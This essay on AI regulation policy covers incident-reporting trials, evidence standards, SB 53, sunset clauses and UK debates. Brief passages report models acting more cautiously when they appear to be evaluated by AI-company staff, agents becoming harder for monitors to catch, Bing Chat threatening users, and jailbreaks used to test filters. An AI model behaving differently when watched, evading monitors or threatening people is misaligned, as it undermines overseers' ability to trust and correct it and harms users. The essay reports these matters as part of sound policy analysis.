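The number of incident reports depends on how willing people are to file them, as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 AI-related errors a year and staff report 10% of them. A new rule raises reporting to 40%, and lessons from the reports cut errors to 800. Reports rise from 100 to 320 even though there are fewer errors. If the regulator then starts fining hospitals with many reports, staff may report only 5% of errors. Errors could rise to 1,200, and the regulator would receive just 60 reports.

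Near misses, meaning errors that somebody catches in time, are even harder to interpret. A rise in their number may mean that the AI makes more mistakes or that reviewers catch more of them.

Auditors can count errors without depending on reporting by reading a random sample of patient records. They can then check how many of the errors they find had already been reported. If they find 100 errors and staff had reported 20 of them, staff report about 20% of errors, so a total of 60 reports would suggest about 300 errors. This assumes that staff are as likely to report the errors auditors find as the ones auditors miss. Both groups are probably more likely to notice obvious errors, in which case the true total is higher.

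### Adversaries, suspicious models and old results

Attackers adapt, so testing a filter against a fixed list of jailbreaks only measures its strength against attacks known when the list was compiled. A better test is to pay attackers to work against the live filter for several weeks and record how their success changes as they learn. Researchers should also track what attackers do after they fail. If a company blocks 100 people and 80 of them get the same help from another company's model, the first company's records will show 100 successes, even though the filter kept only 20 people from getting that help.

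Models may also behave differently during a test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that the AI laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Evaluators can test for this by disguising some tasks as ordinary use and comparing the results. Monitoring may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening.

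Results also go out of date. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, had found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced software developers take 19% longer over their tasks. When some of the same developers took part in a later study, they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because some developers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment. As *Cyborg evals* notes, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If people refuse to work without a tool, researchers can't compare them with a group that doesn't use it. *Cyborg evals* suggests comparing users of the current model with users of the next one instead, which shows what the new model adds but not what AI adds overall.

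An update can also improve one outcome without changing another. The Swedish trial used an older version of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share was almost the same for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that assumed the new version was better at preventing harm would be relying on the surrogate.

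Researchers can freeze the model for the length of a trial, which makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be obsolete by the time the result is published. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and repeating the human trial only when the prediction is worrying. That is sensible for small updates, but the prediction could be far off, as the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work in the Active Site trial shows. When testing a requirement, it is often better to let the software change as usual, record each version and check whether the effect fades, because a rule about human review or incident reports applies to whatever software hospitals are using.

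### A complete test of an incident reporting rule

Experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues agreed most about incident reporting, which makes it a good candidate for a trial. Suppose a health ministry proposes that hospitals report every serious AI-related error, including those caught in time, within seven days. A national team would study the reports and send warnings to the hospitals.

**Population.** The ministry recruits 160 hospitals that use AI to advise on diagnosis or treatment. We assume that serious AI-related errors reach 20 of every 1,000 patients whose care involves this advice.

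The trial compares two groups of hospitals. A randomly chosen half must follow the rule and will receive the warnings, while the other half keep their existing voluntary reporting. Staff have six months to learn the system, and errors are then counted for a year. If a report reveals an immediate danger, the team warns everyone.

The main outcome is the rate of serious errors that reach patients. To measure it, reviewers read 200 randomly chosen records from each hospital, whether or not anybody filed a report, without knowing which group the hospital is in. The ministry also tracks what share of those errors staff had reported, how often hospitals act on a warning, how many patients are injured, and how many hours the reports take. There will be too few injuries to show whether the rule works. Because the rule might also lead staff to write fuller records, reviewers check laboratory results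 and readmissions, which don't depend on what staff choose to write down.

The ministry publishes its decision rule before the trial starts. It estimates that spending the same staff time on extra pharmacist checks would prevent 5 errors per 1,000 patients, so the reporting rule must have a realistic prospect of preventing as many. Each group has 16,000 records. With a correlation of 0.002 between patients in the same hospital, these give about as much information as 11,400 independent records, enough for slightly more than 80% power to detect a fall from 20 to 15 errors per 1,000 patients. The plausible range will extend about 3.6 errors per 1,000 either side of the estimate.

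| Errors prevented per 1,000 patients | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 to 9.6 | Keep the rule and extend it to all hospitals |
| 3 | −0.6 to 6.6 | Continue the trial for one more year |
| 0.5 | −3.1 to 4.1 | Repeal the rule |

The rule is **repealed** if the whole range lies below 5, even if part of it lies above zero, because the time would then be better spent on the pharmacists. If the rule has no effect, the trial has about a 77% chance of leading to repeal after the first year.

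If a report led a software company to fix its product for every hospital, errors would fall in both groups, and this comparison would miss the benefit. The ministry should therefore list each such fix, count how many of the sampled errors it would have prevented, and add that number to the rule's benefit before applying the threshold. This count is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the company might have found the fault anyway, but leaving it out could lead the ministry to repeal a useful rule.

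A reporting rule for frontier AI companies would need a different test, because there are too few companies for a randomised trial and no series of catastrophes to count. With the companies' consent, testers could stage harmless mock incidents on random dates before and after the rule takes effect, and count how many the staff notice and report on time. If staff already reported nine out of ten before the rule, the rule could improve reporting very little.

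## What should be required before good evidence exists?

The hospital trial of incident reporting would take a year and a half to produce its first results. AI companies may release several new models in that time, and legislators have to decide what to require while they wait. A rule they impose early may do nothing, but if they hold off, people may suffer severe harm that a rule would have prevented.

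### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks. They compare the debate over AI with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries promoted biased science and then said that nobody knew enough to act. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

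They also think that the existing evidence on AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers mostly study what they can measure, so they notice a model's open insults more readily than its subtler prejudices. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

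The tobacco comparison doesn't fit AI exactly. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so Congress had good evidence of the harm, and it was fairly obvious that less smoking would reduce it. Legislators considering an AI rule often lack evidence both that the risk is real and that the required control would reduce it. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the danger turned out to be real, and people have less reason to remember false alarms. Still, the history shows that an industry can keep asking for more evidence however much there is, so anyone who asks for more should have to say what result would change their mind.

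The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone some rules. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article they criticise, want a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less demanding measures on weaker evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also proposed four milestones, including research on AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached.

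People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In health policy, evidence usually means randomised trials or data on patients, but governments accept forecasts and theory when they set economic policy. Marginal risk is a middle course between accepting only observed harm, which would exclude nearly everything known about catastrophes, and accepting any plausible story. It is useful because it also helps with choosing the control. If most of the danger from AI-assisted hacking comes from unpatched software, better patching will protect people whether or not the attackers use AI.

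### The case for a high bar

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not change existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he likewise called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Both men face pressure from the industry, but there are good reasons for their position.

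A rule is certain to impose costs, even when its benefit is a guess. Spending $200,000 on compliance means little to the largest AI companies but could put a start-up out of business, so a rule that does nothing for safety may still protect big companies from competition.

Rules are also hard to remove. Companies hire compliance staff and consultants sell training, so the staff and consultants have a reason to defend the requirement. Staff phishing training had become a multi-billion-dollar industry before a large trial found that it barely worked. A rule that applies to everyone also eliminates the comparison group. If every hospital has to review AI advice, nobody can compare them with hospitals that don't. A universal rule can therefore make evidence harder to get, which Casper and colleagues worry is also an effect of waiting for it.

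Blocking a useful product harms people too. When an AI tool injures a patient, journalists can find that patient, but nobody can identify the people a blocked tool would have helped. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI saved radiologists a lot of reading. The trial didn't measure deaths, so a country that banned AI from screening until someone proved it saved lives would still be waiting for that proof.

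These arguments are strongest against rules that keep useful products off the market or are hard to undo, and much weaker against a requirement to file a short report. They also apply the high standard of evidence only to the rule, so while a regulator gathers evidence, companies can keep selling the product without having shown that it is safe.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a rule would cost $10 million and would avert a $40 million loss if it works, but has only a 20% chance of working. Its expected benefit is 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million, which is $2 million less than its cost, so legislators should reject it.

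Now suppose they can first run a test that shows whether the rule works. They adopt the rule and gain 30 if it works, and drop it and lose nothing if it doesn't. Before they know the result, the test is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with 0 for rejecting the rule outright. They should be willing to give up as much as 6 to run the test, even though the rule isn't worth adopting on present evidence.

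Few tests are decisive. If a test passes 90% of working rules and 10% of useless ones, the legislators have an 18% chance of adopting a working rule and an 8% chance of adopting a useless one. The test is then worth up to 0.18 × 30 − 0.08 × 10 = 4.6.

The value of a decisive test also depends on how confident people were to begin with:

| Chance that the rule works | Best choice without a test | Most that a decisive test is worth |
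|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reject | 3 |
| 20% | Reject | 6 |
| 25% | Either | 7.5 |
| 50% | Adopt | 5 |
| 90% | Adopt | 1 |

A test is most useful at 25%, where the expected benefit equals the cost and legislators are most likely to choose wrongly. It is worth nothing if no result would change their choice.

These figures assume that the test gives an immediate answer. If the loss of 40 and the cost of the rule were both spread evenly over four years, a year-long test would use up a quarter of the possible gain and be worth at most 4.5. If the whole loss came in the first year, the result would arrive too late to be worth anything.

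It also matters whether the rule can be reversed. The legislators could adopt it for one year and keep it only if it works. That year would cost 2.5 and save an expected 2. There would then be a 20% chance of keeping a rule that gains another 22.5 over the remaining three years, which adds 4.5. The provisional rule therefore has an expected gain of 4, compared with an expected loss of 2 for the permanent rule, provided that a year is enough to reveal whether it works. But if companies had to spend the whole 10 at the start, on new equipment for instance, dropping the rule later would save nothing, and the expected loss would again be 2. Anthropic's six-week training delay was easy to reverse because the company could just start training.

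Severity can make a test unnecessary. If the loss is 400 instead of 40, the rule is worth adopting as long as its chance of working is above 2.5%. At 20%, the expected benefit is 80, and it would be foolish to let the loss happen while waiting for a trial. GRADE similarly permits strong recommendations on weak evidence for some life-threatening illnesses. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is likewise no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, without accounting for what people lose in the meantime.

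### When the probabilities are guesses

The arithmetic is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000, and that a rule costing 10 a year has a 20% chance of preventing it. A quarter of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher. At 0.005%, the rule's expected benefit is 0.1 a year, far less than its cost. At 1%, the expected benefit is 20 a year, twice the cost.

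A trial of the control wouldn't settle this, because it would measure how well the control works, not how likely the catastrophe is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists quoted by Casper and colleagues, think estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. They conclude that governments shouldn't act on such estimates. But a government that rejects the rule is also relying on a guess, in this case that the expected benefit is below 10.

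Another problem is that someone can always imagine a catastrophe bad enough to justify a rule with a tiny chance of working. The same reasoning could justify a hundred other rules, which together would be too burdensome to adopt.

The calculation is still useful for finding the number the decision depends on. Legislators considering the rule that costs 10 and might avert 40 only need to know whether its chance of working is above 25%, and they may agree on that even if they can't agree whether the chance is 15% or 20%.

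Few tests happen partly because each state counts only its own benefit. If five states are considering the same rule, a decisive test is worth 6 to each of them and 30 in total, but no state would pay more than 6 on its own. A national government or a group of states would have to pay for a test that costs more than that.

### Requirements that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning an ingredient in food is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence may be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would supply the evidence.

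They list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most capable systems with the government, assess the risks, have an independent body assess them too, monitor the systems after release, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had only one, the institute.

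The best argument for making documentation compulsory is that companies can otherwise reduce their legal risk by not looking for dangers. If an engineer writes an email about a dangerous design and someone later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can use the email in court. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about what staff write down. Requiring every developer to record its risk assessments removes some of the advantage of not looking. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare different developers' records, so that a company with unusually thin records would look negligent.

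Critics object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded people. The second answer is convincing, but the first works less well for smaller developers, and a thorough outside assessment of a frontier model involves much more than paperwork.

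A reporting requirement can also fail to produce evidence. Gujarat's regulator treated its yearly audits as little more than a formality, and few employers in New York posted a bias audit. Before requiring a report, a government should be able to name a decision that the report might change. For incident reports, that decision could be whether to warn other hospitals.

Giving outside researchers access produces evidence that companies have little reason to look for. Researchers often have to jailbreak a model to find out whether a safeguard works, but companies' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research done under agreed rules. Security researchers in the United States already have some similar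 protections. A safe harbour would place little burden on companies, though they would need a way to tell researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is the main attempt at a law of this kind for frontier AI. As passed in September 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report on the risks of each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't specify which safeguards a model must have.

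*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing such laws from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay could leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies know most about their own models, so they choose their risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check what the companies say.

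How much anyone learns will depend on questions that California is still settling, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The second point is important because most of the incidents listed in the 2025 law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, but near misses are much more common and people can often learn as much from them.

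The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, so a precise commitment carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. If frameworks get vaguer, the state will learn less from them. Officials could check for this by counting the testable commitments in each company's framework every year.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Comparing states won't show whether this approach reduces harm, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state. But California could find out whether its law produces useful evidence by recording what officials did differently because of each report.

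### Rules with an end date

Legislators can write a rule so that it changes when the evidence does. A review date requires someone to look at the results by a certain day. A sunset clause ends the rule on that day unless legislators renew it, so the people who want to keep the rule have to argue for it.

If a rule expires after three years and nobody has collected data on it or on a comparison group, legislators will know about as much as they did at the start. They will probably renew it out of habit or drop it because the lobbying has changed. The law should therefore state who will measure what, and which result would end the rule. A 2019 US law already does part of this by requiring federal agencies to plan how they will gather evidence and to appoint an official to oversee evaluations.

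Sunset clauses suit rules against everyday harms better than rules against catastrophes. After three years, a hospital rule will have been tested on thousands of errors, but a rule against biological attacks will probably not have been tested at all. People may then conclude from the lack of attacks that they never needed the rule. For rare disasters, it is safer to set a review date and keep the rule unless someone shows that it is useless or that another control works better.

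A regulator can also start with strict oversight and relax it in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond the 500th patient, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Acne is a sensible place to begin. If the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, most mistakes should be mild and easy to correct. How much the first patients can reveal depends on how common the mistakes are:

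| Unsuitable prescriptions | Chance of none in the first 100 patients | Chance of none in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 78% |

The first stage will therefore expose an AI that is often wrong, as long as the physicians recognise its mistakes. But a perfect record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and over 500 patients with about 0.6%. Error rates that low may be good enough for acne cream, but they wouldn't be for a drug that could kill someone.

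Some patients are also at more risk than others. Doctors usually avoid certain acne treatments, such as retinoids, during pregnancy. If 1% of patients are pregnant, the first 100 will include about one and the first 500 about five, which is far too few to show whether the AI reliably asks about pregnancy.

The physician's approval is a surrogate outcome. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, so the pilot could pass 100 patients before anyone knows whether their skin has improved. Because a physician can correct each of the first 100 prescriptions, those patients' results show how well the AI and the physician do together. The best evidence about the AI alone is how often physicians change its choices. But that rate may understate the AI's errors if physicians tend to accept its choices, as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions. The state could avoid this by having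 physicians write their own prescription for some patients before they see the AI's.

A staged rule also needs an error rate at which oversight stays the same or tightens again, because the pilot will reach its 500th patient whether the AI does well or badly. Oversight should probably go back a stage after a major update, since results from 500 patients treated by the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

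### Who brings the evidence

Regulators also get evidence by asking for it. US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and have to consider them before deciding. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help classify them.

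Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues think these citation patterns conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they suspect those calls may be a way to delay regulation.

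The finding counts against companies that demand evidence from regulators and then supply little. But a comment can cite many sources without offering good evidence. A company may describe what happened when it tried a filter on its own users, which would be more useful than a dozen articles but might include no citations. Tran and colleagues didn't examine what commenters used their sources to argue, or whether the comments influenced anyone. Their categories also don't separate evidence that a risk exists from evidence that a control works. A comment could cite 50 papers on the dangers of AI and still give an agency no reason to think its proposed rule would help.

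Commenters of every kind often cited themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56% did so at least once, and 38 of them, spread across companies, universities and other groups, made more than half of all the self-citations. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which researchers publish before formal peer review. That is unsurprising in such a fast-moving field, but it means regulators have to judge much of the research themselves.

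Agencies could get better evidence by asking commenters specific questions instead of inviting general views. For a proposed audit rule, an agency could ask what share of companies would comply, what share of faults auditors find and what each audit costs. It could also ask commenters how they know.

### Who has to prove what

In Britain, the argument is now about what developers should have to show before they release a model. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that in April 2026 the government still wanted to regulate most AI where people use it. Under that approach, showing that a use is safe falls mostly to the hospital or bank that uses the model and to its regulator.

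The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to move more of the burden to developers. In September it published possible questions for four AI companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing. Two months later, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Among them are the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release", independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and any power to halt a release. The committee recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks.

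There is a good case for making developers prove that a model is safe before they can sell it. They profit from the release, and they can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else because they have the model, the test results and the engineers. The requirement also removes their incentive to avoid looking for safety problems.

But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, and some risk remains even after hundreds of tests find no harm. The duty only makes sense with a standard, such as a level of risk that the evidence has to rule out. The committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk as the first gap, and says that decisions about what is acceptable must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament. Without those definitions, a developer could meet the duty by submitting many tests that no one has shown to predict harm.

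The burden should also be heavier when a mistake can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. By the logic of the decision example, a company might reasonably release a hosted model to a few users on moderate evidence and learn from the results, but it should need much stronger evidence before publishing the same model's weights.

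The government has moved closer to the committee's position. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks, according to the transcript that the committee's chair published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose experts believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". This is weak support for a ban, but it is enough to justify a duty to report, which would place little burden on developers and would reduce the uncertainty.

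Even when the government places a duty on developers, it still has to justify its own requirements. If it requires a particular test before release, it should be able to show that models that pass do less harm than models that fail. Until it can, it should treat the test as provisional too.
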